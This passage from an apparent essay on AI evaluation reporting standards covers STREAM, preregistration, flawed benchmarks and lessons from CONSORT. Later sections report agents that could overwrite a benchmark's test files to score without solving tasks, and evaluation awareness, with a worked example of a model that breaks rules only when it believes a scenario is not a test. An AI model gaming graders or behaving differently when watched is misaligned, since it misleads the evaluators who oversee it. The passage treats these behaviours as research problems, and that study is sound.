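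The companies' responses changed the scores even more. After seeing their draft scores, companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures for an average of 18.9 indicators, and the average final score was 9.7 points higher than the draft. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Some of these changes corrected the scorers' mistakes and others rewarded new disclosures, so the rise only partly reflects scoring errors. A company's score also depends partly on how much effort it puts into answering the researchers, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge. A shift of 10 points could easily reorder the seven companies in the middle of the index, which scored between 26 and 46, but it could not close the gap between IBM's 95 and xAI's 14.

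The consistency of the Future of Life Institute's grades is harder to judge because the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. Reviewers could also choose how much weight to give each indicator, so two might give a company the same grade for different reasons. Letter grades can also exaggerate small differences. OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 appears as a C in the index's summary table and as a C+ in its text.

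Even if graders agreed more often, they would not have tested whether the reports are accurate. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It also has difficulty distinguishing a company that does poor testing from one that merely discloses little.

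## Can a report meet every requirement when the evaluation is flawed?

It can. McCaslin and colleagues, who wrote the STREAM standard, say that a report can comply even if its evaluations are "highly flawed", as long as it gives outside reviewers the information they need to find the flaws. They add that nobody should use the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe. Ghosh and colleagues give a similar warning about the completeness score in their Evaluation Cards, listing its key limitation as "adequacy not rigor".

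Other sciences have the same problem. *Use as Directed?* (2025), a comparison of software tools that check published papers for rigour, notes that researchers can report a completed study well even if they didn't conduct it rigorously. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, worry that factsheets filled in after an AI evaluation can cover up questionable practices, "giving a false sense of quality".

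McCaslin and colleagues' condition that reviewers can find the flaws from the report therefore matters a great deal. An invented example shows that a developer can meet all the criteria with a report that doesn't let reviewers find the flaws.

### A complete report on a test with a faulty answer key

Suppose a developer has a test of laboratory troubleshooting with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. A group of science undergraduates took it last year and averaged 60%. The developer adopts 60% as its rule-out threshold, as in STREAM's hypothetical case, and registers the threshold with an outside party. Before testing its new model, the developer reorders the answer options in case the model saw the original answer letters during training. Because of a bug, the reordering script moves the correct option on 300 questions without updating the answer key, so the key lists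 a wrong answer for each of them.

The model's true accuracy is 75%, and it scores 75% on the 700 unaffected questions. On the other 300, it gets a mark only if it makes the particular mistake that the key rewards. It answers a quarter of the questions wrongly, and if its mistakes fall evenly across the three wrong options, it picks the rewarded one 8.3% of the time. Its expected score is then

0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 8.3% = 55%.

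With 1,000 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 58%. The whole interval is below the 60% threshold, so the developer rules out the capability, even though the model is much more accurate than the undergraduates. With the faulty key, the undergraduates would have averaged only 46%. A model would need a true accuracy of more than 83% to reach the threshold, and one that answered every question correctly would score 70%. Using more questions with the same rate of errors in the key would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

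The developer doesn't know about the bug and reports everything else honestly:

| What STREAM asks about | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| Number of questions | 1,000, all of them used |
| Format and scoring | Four options, one point for each answer that matches the key; options reordered since the original version to limit the effect of memorisation |
| Origin and checking of the key | Written by two microbiologists with doctorates, both employees; nobody checked it after the reordering |
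| Score and uncertainty | 55%, with a 95% interval of 52% to 58%, from one run |
| Human baseline | An average of 60%, with its interval and details of the undergraduates; they took the version from before the reordering |
| Threshold | A score below 60% rules out the capability; fixed before the run |

Each of these entries would earn full marks if it included the brief justifications that STREAM requires. For the answer key criterion, the developer only has to report whether it took any quality-control measures and, if so, what they were, so an honest "no" is enough. The bug doesn't prevent the developer from meeting the other criteria, such as those on elicitation and on its overall conclusion. The report could therefore satisfy all 20 criteria that apply to a multiple-choice test with a human baseline.

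The report could also be true if the developer words it carefully, because the model's answers matched the answer key 55% of the time. But the evaluation is unsound because the key is wrong, and the conclusion is unsupported because the threshold comes from a test with a different key.

A careful reader has some reason to be suspicious, because the developer changed the options, didn't recheck the key, and compared the model with people who had taken the earlier version. But the reader can't tell from the report whether the script failed, because the report would contain the same words and numbers if the script had worked and the model's true accuracy were 55%.

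The sample question that STREAM requires is unlikely to reveal the flaw. McCaslin and colleagues' template has a space for a high-scoring answer, which on this test means one that matched the key. About 25 of the model's 550 matching answers come from questions with a faulty key. If the developer picks one of the 550 at random, the chance that it comes from a faulty question is less than 5%, and even then a reader would need to know enough biology to notice.

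The outcome would be different if the developer knew about the fault. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) treats reporting quality as a separate part of its checklist. When benchmark developers can't avoid a flaw, such as an AI grader that sometimes makes mistakes, it asks them for qualitative and quantitative evidence of how much the flaw matters. In the invented case, a reader told that 300 keys were wrong could work backwards from 55% to a true accuracy of about 75%, on the same assumption about the model's mistakes. Reporting requirements therefore work much better for flaws that developers know about than for flaws they have missed.

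Even a perfect answer key would not make the test a good measure of laboratory skill. *Rigor in AI* (2025) describes checklists and documentation as ways to record methodological choices explicitly, and treats construct validity as a foundation that rigorous work also needs. Under STREAM, developers briefly justify why a test suits the capability of concern. A developer could write that people who troubleshoot well on paper also do so at the bench, and get credit for the justification whether or not the claim is true.

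### Choosing which result to report

A developer can also mislead readers without making any mistake in its test or its report. Suppose the developer corrects the answer key and then tests ten variants of its next model, each on 100 questions drawn at random from the 1,000. Each variant would get 65% of the full test right, but their scores on the samples will differ by chance, with a standard error of about 4.8 percentage points.

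On average, the highest of ten such scores is about 1.5 standard errors above the mean, and the lowest is about 1.5 below it. Here, the highest would typically be about 72% and the lowest about 58%. A developer advertising its model's scientific skill would want to publish the highest score, while one hoping to rule out a dangerous capability would want to publish the lowest. A single variant has about a one-in-eight chance of scoring below the 60% threshold, but the chance that at least one of the ten does so is about three in four.

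The developer can then release the lowest-scoring variant and report, truthfully, that it answered 58 of 100 randomly chosen questions correctly. Readers could see from the wide confidence interval that chance may have affected the score, but not that the score was the lowest of ten. A longer test reduces the problem. With 1,000 questions per variant, the lowest score would be about 2.3 points too low, or less if the variants tended to get the same questions wrong.

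STREAM offers limited protection against this. The heading of its uncertainty criterion refers to the number of runs conducted, but the detailed text requires the number included in the reported statistics, which here is one. The alternative-conditions criterion is partly meant to discourage cherry-picking, but it concerns major differences that matter for safety, such as the level of safeguards, so nine near-identical variants might not count. A strict grader could argue that the developer should have listed every model version it tested, but would have to know that the other nine existed.

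Something similar has happened on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by asking users to vote between two models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit, found that some companies could test many variants privately and publish only the score they preferred. The researchers counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. They also proved that, when scores vary by chance, the best score among several variants is higher on average than the score of any one variant.

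To see how much chance could affect scores, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model called Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily produce a gap this size. But a developer that could withdraw the lower score would have gained four places without improving its model. In a second trial, two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, and choosing the better version to release is ordinary product development. But the winning score is misleading to the extent that it reflects luck, which readers can't estimate without knowing about the other entries. Because the researchers could not see the scores of Meta's private variants, they showed that Meta had the opportunity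 to benefit but not how much it benefited.

Developers can make the same kind of choice between whole benchmarks. Carro and colleagues looked at recent system cards from some of the largest developers and found very little about whether the companies had run other benchmarks and left out the results. When developers justified their choice of benchmarks at all, they mostly cited the benchmarks' popularity.

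### What preregistration can prevent

Carro and colleagues propose preregistration as a remedy. Their protocol, PREP-Eval, divides an evaluation into six phases: setting goals, designing the evaluation, planning the project, collecting data, analysing it, and drawing conclusions. At the end of the planning phase, the evaluator submits the plan to a repository that records the date. At the end of the last phase, the evaluator files a final report that explains any departures from the plan. The evaluator can make the plan public or share it only with a trusted outside party, which would suit tests of weapons-related knowledge.

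A plan like this would make the ten-variant trick much harder. The developer could not quietly swap in another variant if it had registered a test of one, and readers would expect ten results if it had registered all ten. It could still change the plan for a good reason, such as a broken test environment, but it would have to explain the change. PREP-Eval also permits exploratory analyses, and a reader who has the plan can see which ones the evaluator added later.

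STREAM covers less. For full credit on its criterion about what would have changed the overall conclusion, a developer must state whether it registered that interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. "No" is an acceptable answer, as it is for the answer key. A developer that registers its 60% threshold could keep to it and still choose the lowest of ten scores, because the criterion doesn't require a plan for which variants to test or which results to publish.

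Preregistration also works only if the evaluator hasn't already run the test. Someone could secretly run a study and then register the plan that worked, which Carro and colleagues call covert "post-registration". They argue that public registration discourages this because reviewers may ask for changes that would make the secret results no longer fit the plan. A private plan that nobody reviews gives less protection. A developer could register ten private plans and disclose only the one that turned out well, unless whoever holds the plans reveals how many there were.

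*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for researchers who use language models to label data. These researchers can try prompts until the model gives the result they want, which is a form of p-hacking. A dated plan doesn't prove that they haven't already done this, because anyone can run a released model at any time. Under the proposed rule, researchers register the whole procedure and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards.

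Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In the first, models judged whether AI had written scientific peer reviews from 2020. The researchers presumed it had written none of them. In the second, models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, and the later day should have had fewer about half the time. The researchers ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. When a combination produced a false result on one model, it failed to do so on the next model 73.9% of the time in the first task and 72.7% in the second. They also registered their own trial in March 2026. Seven combinations had produced false results on the previous model, and six of them did not do so on the first eligible model released after registration.

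The food-diary figure may show protection against lucky results more than against prompts that reliably push a model towards the wrong answer. The task had 100 pairs of days, and Thomas and colleagues counted a result as false if the model chose the later day at least 53% of the time. A model that guessed at random would reach 53% in about 31% of attempts, so a result that came entirely from luck would fail to repeat about 69% of the time, which is close to the 72.7% they observed. The finding is still relevant because lucky results are the problem with the ten variants.

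A developer would find this rule harder to follow with its own models. It could register its plan before training ends, but it can test unfinished versions, and a setup that gives a convenient result on a late version will probably do so on the final one. Thomas and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the protection could fall to about 50% when they restricted the eligible models to a single company. Outside evaluators can follow the rule more easily. If SecureBio had registered its plan before OpenAI gave it access to GPT-6.2 Astra, readers could be confident that SecureBio hadn't tried the tests on that model first.

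None of this would have corrected the faulty answer key. The developer registered its threshold and followed its plan, but still reached the wrong conclusion. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a blog post about a related proposal, concedes that preregistering "offers no guarantees of greater construct validity", though it may help authors notice when their measure no longer matches what they meant to study.

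PREP-Eval might have caught the bug in a different way, by telling evaluators to verify the quality of their data, run pilot tests and inspect unusual results. A pilot in which a strong model kept "failing" easy questions could have led someone to check the answer key. But Carro and colleagues largely leave two important questions to others: how to design a new test and how to use the results when deciding about deployment.

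They also accept that PREP-Eval takes more effort than ordinary reporting and doesn't suit very short timelines. That is a serious limitation for leading developers, which usually write their reports on tight commercial schedules, according to McCaslin and colleagues. Some evaluators do preregister, however. Carro and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which has said that it does so and that this speeds up its work.

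### Sound tests with poor reports

A sound evaluation can also have an incomplete report. Suppose a second developer runs the troubleshooting test with a correct answer key. Two outside biologists check a sample of the answers, and the team tries several prompts and removes the model's safeguards. The model scores 75%, so the developer decides that it can't rule out the capability and starts further tests. Its published report covers all this in one sentence, which gives only the model's score and the undergraduates' average of 60%.

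This developer might get half a point for each of the two figures and almost nothing else, while the developer with the faulty key could get 20 points out of 20. Ranked by completeness, the worse evaluation would come far ahead of the better one, which led to the right decision. Careful teams may tend to write fuller reports, and researchers have studied this relationship in medicine. But even if the tendency is strong, a reader couldn't use it to decide which of these two results to believe.

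Readers of the one-sentence report can't tell that outside biologists checked the answer key, so they have good reason to ask for more information before relying on the result. The developer could fix the report in an afternoon by describing what it did, while the first developer would have to correct its key and regrade every answer.

### What a critic can do with a complete report

Defenders of reporting standards can reply that nobody can criticise an evaluation they can't see. On this view, STREAM's purpose is to give critics a starting point, so it is unfair to blame the standard for not revealing the faulty key.

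The reply is a good one, as the example shows. A reader can use the reported score, the number of options and the threshold to calculate what share of the keys would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion. If the model's mistakes fall evenly across the wrong options, that share is about 11%. With more wrong keys than that, a score of 55% would correspond to a true accuracy above 60%. The critic can then object that the developer's conclusion requires nearly nine in ten keys to be right, and that the developer admits it didn't check them after changing the options. McCaslin and colleagues note that earlier work has found errors even in multiple-choice tests, so the objection is plausible. A critic who had only the one-sentence report would have almost nothing to calculate with.

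An objection like this could also lead to a simple check. If the developer let an expert examine ten questions chosen at random, there would be a 97% chance that at least one had a faulty answer key. But the developer has to agree to the check, or someone has to have the power to require it. Until the check is done, the critic has shown only that the conclusion is insecure.

The reply is much weaker against selective reporting. A critic can question an unchecked key because the developer has disclosed it, but can't question nine variants that the report never mentions. A standard could require developers to state how many variants and runs they tested, including those they left out. A company that omitted the nine from its count would then be failing a requirement or making a false statement, which it might be less willing to do than stay silent. An outsider would still need a registered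 plan or access to the developer's test logs to verify the number.

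## Which flaws can outsiders find by reading, and which require the test or the model?

An expert who looked at ten questions would probably have found the faulty answer key in the invented example, but someone with only the report could not have. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found serious problems in several widely used tests. They could find some of these problems from the published report alone, but for others they needed the questions, the grading software or the model itself. The access needed to find a flaw largely determines whether fuller reporting would have exposed it sooner.

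### Reading the report

Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro on 27 June 2025. The version that Reed and colleagues read had no human scores for its six chemical and biological tests, so they added expert scores from other papers to Google's chart. Gemini outperformed the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

Their paper came out in October, so outsiders took about four months to supply the missing scores. Google could have avoided the delay by including the scores, and could also have made a fairer comparison. On the virology test, the experts had to identify every correct answer to a question, while Gemini had to choose only one, so the borrowed expert baseline makes Gemini look better than it should.

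The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) covers the same virology test and avoids both problems. It states that the model answered only the 107 text-only questions out of the test's 279, and that experts scored 21.1% on those 107. Readers can therefore see that the model's score doesn't extend to questions with images.

### Reading the benchmark's paper

Model reports often include little about how a public benchmark was developed, so readers who want to know what a score means may have to find the paper that introduced it. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched about 46,000 papers from leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark or substantially modified one.

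About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" tend to be. Only 53% gave evidence that the test measured what it was meant to, 32% included a comparison with people, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

A careful reader can also find less obvious problems. Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that doesn't allow calculators, so the questions use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score on those questions wouldn't predict how well it does with larger numbers, which are hard for language models.

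These gaps appeared in peer-reviewed papers published from 2018 to 2024. Bean and colleagues recommend that authors publish a completed checklist and explain every item they skipped. A completed checklist would make a missing statistical test hard to overlook. It would do less to settle whether a definition is contested or an argument for validity is convincing, because experts disagree on both. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

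### Examining the questions and answers

Checking a benchmark's questions takes expert time, even when the questions are public. In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a description of a problem in an open-source program and writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. Before releasing the benchmark in August 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 candidate problems, with three engineers per problem, and kept 500.

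OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of those problems, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Most of the flawed tests were too strict. One required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a working fix could fail. Other tests checked for features that the description omitted.

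The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3, so it doesn't mean that most of the benchmark is flawed. But the 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the full 500. If nobody could pass those except by luck, a perfect programmer would score 83.6% without luck. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the flaws could account for most of the gap between that score and 100%.

OpenAI found these flaws in its own benchmark after 18 months. Outsiders could have found them sooner because the problems are public, and some had already found the opposite fault. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, from July 2025, cites work showing that incorrect fixes by AI agents had passed the tests on 5.2% of the problems.

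A more complete model report probably wouldn't have exposed the strict tests. A developer could have truthfully written that three engineers had reviewed every problem, which sounds like good quality control. A list of the problems that strong models kept failing would have been more useful, because critics would have known where to look.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer and more realistic tasks, but later withdrew the advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind the withdrawal. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated those tasks and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken. Software engineers who reviewed the same 286 tasks judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, but the true figure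 could be higher because neither review covered the tasks the filter had not flagged.

By then, leading models' scores on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model scoring 80.3% passed about 587 tasks. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some tests were weak enough to accept incomplete fixes. On other tasks, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the original code.

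Outsiders couldn't look for errors in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, because its publisher, the research organisation Epoch AI, keeps nearly all of them private. OpenAI, which funded the work, also has access to many of them. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), which announced the benchmark, disclosed that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems.

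In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a second version in June, 19 months after the launch. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the old set.

Epoch reported on its quality control at the launch, but the figure it gave was probably far too low. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch added problems after the launch and the two reviews may have counted errors differently. But if 42% of the original problems had errors, the chance of finding at most one with an error would be less than 1 in 3,000 even in a sample of only 20, so bad luck in sampling can't plausibly explain the first figure. More likely, the early reviewers missed errors that AI tools later helped to find.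 OpenAI also says better models have made flaws in its coding benchmarks easier to detect.

Some flaws become obvious when someone compares a model's answer with the key. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to examine answers that six physics benchmarks had marked wrong. On three benchmarks based on public exercises and exam-style problems, only 4 of the 152 cases were real mistakes by the model. The rest came from faulty questions, keys or grading.

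In one case, GPT-5.6-Sol gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball. The answer key gave the equivalent √6P/18, but the grading software compared the form of the two expressions and gave the model no credit. The benchmark came out in 2025, so the fault lasted for roughly a year. Anyone who saw the two answers could have found it with a line of algebra, and publishing a few answers that the software had marked wrong would probably have exposed it much sooner. The high-scoring sample answer in STREAM's template wouldn't reveal this kind of fault.

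Ansari and colleagues' corrections raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions written by experts, from 47.3% to 78.7%. The corrected score may be somewhat too high, because for this benchmark the physicists examined only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt in an earlier run. They therefore removed flawed questions that had counted against the model but kept any that had counted in its favour.

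### Examining the test's software

Tests of AI agents have more parts that can fail, because the agent uses tools in a simulated environment and software has to judge the outcome. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers reporting and two conditions for a sound test. The first is that an agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the capability being tested. The second is that the grader should record a success exactly when the agent has completed the task.

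The researchers applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in their tasks, seven had flaws in their grading, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The researchers then ran experiments to measure how much particular flaws mattered and also used the checklist to repair an eleventh benchmark, CVE-Bench.

| Benchmark | What agents do | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
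| τ-bench, airline tasks | Handle customers' requests | An agent that does nothing passes the tasks that are meant to be impossible | 38% for doing nothing |
| SWE-Lancer | Add features to software | Agents can overwrite the files that test their work | Up to 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench | Write code for graphics chips | The test inputs vary too little to reveal some errors | About 31 points too high |
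| OSWorld, browser tasks | Operate a computer | Websites changed after the release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |
| CVE-Bench | Attack web applications | The grader counted an attack if a command appeared in a log, even if it never ran | 32.5 points too high |

The agent that did nothing on τ-bench beat one based on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. τ-bench had been public for about a year by then. Finding the flaw required the benchmark's files and a trivial program, but no advanced model. If the τ-bench paper had reported a score for doing nothing, readers would have noticed the problem immediately. The other flaws in the table are harder to expose through reporting, because someone first has to suspect them and examine the code. An accurate report on OSWorld could also have become misleading later, since the websites changed after the release.

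Some researchers now describe their own work against the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) tests whether AI agents can improve on published machine-learning methods in science. It names the lack of a baseline from human researchers as its main gap, so readers know not to conclude that the agents match scientists. It also states that the agents had no access to the hidden test data. A reader would want to check this in the released code, because agents could overwrite SWE-Lancer's test files even though they were password-protected.

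### Running the model

In OpenAI's report on o3, published on 16 April 2025, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of the virology test in which the model chooses one answer. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. When SecureBio ran both models on that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

The gap is probably real. On a test of about 300 questions, chance would produce a nine-point difference between equally good models only about once in 40 comparisons. The two versions had slightly different question sets, but as Reed and colleagues suggest, the easier format may have reached its limit. A reader would have had little reason to suspect this, because a score of 59% seems to leave plenty of room for improvement.

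Reed and colleagues pointed out the discrepancy in October 2025, about six months after OpenAI's report. OpenAI had disclosed the answer format but hadn't discussed how it might affect the comparison. A sentence on this effect would have warned readers not to conclude that o3 was no better at virology than o1, but finding out how much better it was still required running both models.

Rerunning a test can also reveal scoring problems. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, gave GPT-5.6-Sol 32.3% on the 70 challenges in CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics. Ansari and colleagues ran the model on 56 of these challenges and got 82.6% before changing any wording. The 14 missing challenges can't explain the difference, because even if the model had failed all of them, it would have scored about 66% on the full set.

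Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in how the two groups evaluated the answers. They had no access to the official solutions, so their physicists worked out their own solutions. Errors in either set could explain part of the gap, as could the grading software. Artificial Analysis doesn't publish its verdicts on individual challenges. If it did, outsiders could check which group was right where the two disagreed.

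Running one model may not be enough to find problems with construct validity. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. If two tests measure the same thing, a model that does well on one should usually do well on the other. BBQ is supposed to measure social bias, but its accuracy rankings matched those of reasoning tests more closely than those of other bias tests.

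This doesn't prove that BBQ fails to measure bias. Desai and colleagues found that rankings on safety tests with the same label often agreed only weakly, perhaps because the tests' creators meant different things by words such as "bias". But a model's BBQ score may improve only because the model has become better at reasoning. Commercial reports often include no other bias test, so this is a serious gap.

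Other researchers had noticed BBQ's link with reasoning in 2023, a year after the benchmark's release, but recent reports still relied on it. Fuller reporting on one model wouldn't have revealed the link, which appears only across many models. Developers can help by publishing their scores on each question, which researchers could combine across companies.

### Flaws the evaluator may not know about

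Three problems are especially hard to detect, even for a developer with full access to its own model and test.

Contamination can remain hidden because a developer may train on test material without realising it. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the benchmark's problems and solutions and had it question three other models for up to 15 turns to try to get them to recall details. All three had memorised some of the material. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one problem's description and original fix when given only the problem's identification number.

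Contamination can also help a model pass a flawed test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One test required a setting that the problem description didn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the program's release notes. In such cases, the score reflects what the model has already seen more than how well it can program.

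Outsiders with access to a model and the benchmark's solutions can run this kind of check. They can also test the model on new, similar questions. Bean and colleagues cite a case in which models did significantly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But neither method can rule out contamination, because a model may have learned something useful from the test material without being able to recite it.

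Developers could search their training data for test questions, though none in the 2025 transparency index disclosed how much the two overlapped. Requiring developers to search and publish the result would expose some contamination sooner. It would expose much more than requiring them only to state whether they had searched.

Weak elicitation is hard to detect because nobody knows the highest score a model could reach. On the Humanity's Last Exam physics questions that Ansari and colleagues retained, GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 78.7% accuracy per attempt, but it got 91.4% of the questions right at least once in four attempts. A developer that reported only the average would be truthful but would understate what the model could do for a user who can try several times and recognise a good answer.

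Disclosing an evaluation's settings helps critics identify possible weaknesses, but reports often omit the settings. Epoch AI, for example, publishes the prompt it uses for FrontierMath. The model must submit an answer after 660,000 tokens (fragments of text), and the attempt ends at a million. A critic can ask whether a higher limit would help, but has to run the model to find out. A higher score from the same model on the same test would show that the original elicitation was too weak. If nobody gets a higher score, the original elicitation may have been good, or everyone may have missed the same technique.

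The third problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. While working on a SWE-bench Verified problem, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." Its instructions may have mentioned tests, and trying to anticipate the grader does little harm in a programming exercise. It would matter much more in a test of whether a model obeys restrictions or conceals its abilities.

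Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of the situations it believes are real but never when it suspects a test, and it recognises 80% of the test scenarios as tests. The evaluator would see violations in 2% of scenarios and could honestly report that rate, although the rate in ordinary use would be 10%. If the evaluator also knew and reported the 80%, a reader could divide the 2% by the 20% of scenarios the model did not recognise and recover the true rate.

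Evaluators are unlikely to know how often the model recognises that it is being tested. They can count how often it mentions being tested in its reasoning, and a reporting standard could require that count. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so the true figure could be much higher. A better check is to make the scenarios more realistic and see whether the model's behaviour changes. This requires access to the model and a good knowledge of how people use it, and developers usually have more of both than outsiders do.

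## Do reporting standards improve the work they describe?

Developers might run better evaluations if they have to report how they ran them. A developer that must state whether anyone rechecked the answer key after changing the test may recheck the key rather than write "no". If this happened often, a reporting standard would improve evaluations even though it applies only to the reports.

It is too early to test whether reporting standards improve AI evaluations, since STREAM dates only from August 2025. McCaslin and colleagues say such standards have helped older fields, including clinical medicine and machine learning. Researchers have studied the standards in both fields, but have mostly measured whether reports became more complete. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) likewise criticizes research on checklists and documentation for mostly measuring the quality of reporting and not whether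 anyone can reproduce the results.

### CONSORT and the reporting of medical trials

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients to treatments by chance, so any differences between the groups before treatment are due to luck. In the mid-1990s, an international group of trial researchers, statisticians, epidemiologists and journal editors became concerned that articles described these trials poorly. They wrote CONSORT, which consists of a checklist, a diagram of how participants moved through the trial, and an explanatory text.

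The 2001 checklist has 22 items. Among other things, authors should explain how they chose the number of participants, generated the random sequence of treatments, and concealed that sequence from the person enrolling patients. A doctor who knew which treatment the next patient would get could steer healthier patients towards the new treatment and make it look better than it is.

More than 600 biomedical journals endorse CONSORT, according to *Update on the endorsement of CONSORT by high impact factor journals*. A journal that endorses CONSORT may require authors to submit the checklist, or may only recommend CONSORT in its instructions to authors.

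The best evidence on CONSORT's effects comes from a review for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarises the results. The reviewers found 50 earlier evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Their main comparison was between journals that endorsed CONSORT and journals that did not, on 27 outcomes: the 22 CONSORT items, four details about blinding, and a total score. Endorsing journals did better on 25 of the 27. Five differences, in the total score and the first four items in this table, were statistically significant at the 1% level.

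| What the article should describe | Rate in endorsing journals relative to others | 99% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment of the random sequence | 1.81 | 1.25–2.61 |
| How the researchers chose the sample size | 1.61 | 1.13–2.29 |
| How they generated the random sequence | 1.59 | 1.38–1.84 |
| Scientific background and rationale | 1.07 | 1.01–1.14 |
| Details of the treatments | 1.00 | 0.95–1.05 |
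| Who could take part | 0.95 | 0.56–1.62 |

If 30% of trials in other journals described concealment adequately, the first figure implies that about 54% of trials in endorsing journals would. That is a large gain in the reporting of a step that matters for the result. The gain for scientific background is tiny, and it was no longer statistically significant when the reviewers left out evaluations that did not strictly fit their definition of endorsement.

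None of the 50 evaluations had a randomised design, so CONSORT may not have caused all of the difference. Journals that endorse it may have stricter editors or attract better-organised researchers. Comparing the same journals before and after endorsement would partly address this, but only 11 evaluations did so, and for 15 of the 27 outcomes, fewer than five of those 11 provided data. Four of the five authors disclose that they help to run CONSORT or work for it. Even so, they conclude cautiously that endorsement "may benefit" completeness and that reporting is still not good enough.

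Even if CONSORT caused the whole improvement, the 27 outcomes measure only what the articles describe. More articles may describe allocation concealment because more researchers now conceal the allocation sequence, or because the same number do and more of them mention it. The review can't show which explanation is correct, and only the first would mean that the trials had improved.

### Whether well-reported studies are well-run studies

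Medical researchers use separate risk-of-bias tools to judge whether the way a study was conducted could have distorted its results. If 40% of the participants drop out of a trial, the authors can meet CONSORT's requirement by saying so, but a risk-of-bias assessor would probably count the dropouts against the trial.

The same distinction applies to STROBE, a 22-item checklist for studies in which researchers observe people without assigning them treatments. *The Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE) Statement* (von Elm, Altman and colleagues, 2007) presents the checklist as recommendations on what an accurate and complete report should include. Anyone can score an article by counting the items it meets, but it would be a mistake to read that score as a grade for the study.

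*Quality of Reporting and Study Design of CKD Cohort Studies Assessing Mortality* compared reporting scores with methods scores for 37 studies of deaths among older people with chronic kidney disease, using STROBE for the reporting and three other tools for the methods. In most cases the scores agreed well, but some articles scored high on methods and low on reporting, and others the reverse. The agreement may look stronger than it is. Someone who judges methods from an article can credit only what the article describes, so poor reporting tends to lower both scores.

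*Characteristics and research waste of immunotherapy randomized clinical trials* examined 74 trials. Of these, 62 met the researchers' standard for adequate reporting, but 37 of the 74 had at least one avoidable design flaw. Even if all 12 poorly reported trials were flawed, at least 25 of the 62 well-reported trials (40%) were flawed too.

The pass mark for reporting can't have been very demanding. About 26 of the 74 articles didn't explain how the researchers generated the random sequence, so at least 14 must have passed without this basic detail. A stricter standard might have passed fewer flawed trials, but the result is still a reason not to treat "adequately reported" as a sign of good design.

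Good reporting of one part of a trial may not carry over to another. *Quality of radiotherapy reporting in randomized controlled trials of prostate cancer* found that trials that described the radiotherapy adequately were less likely to show bias in reporting side effects, but no less likely to show it in reporting their main results on whether the treatment worked. The sample was small, so the second finding could reflect a lack of data.

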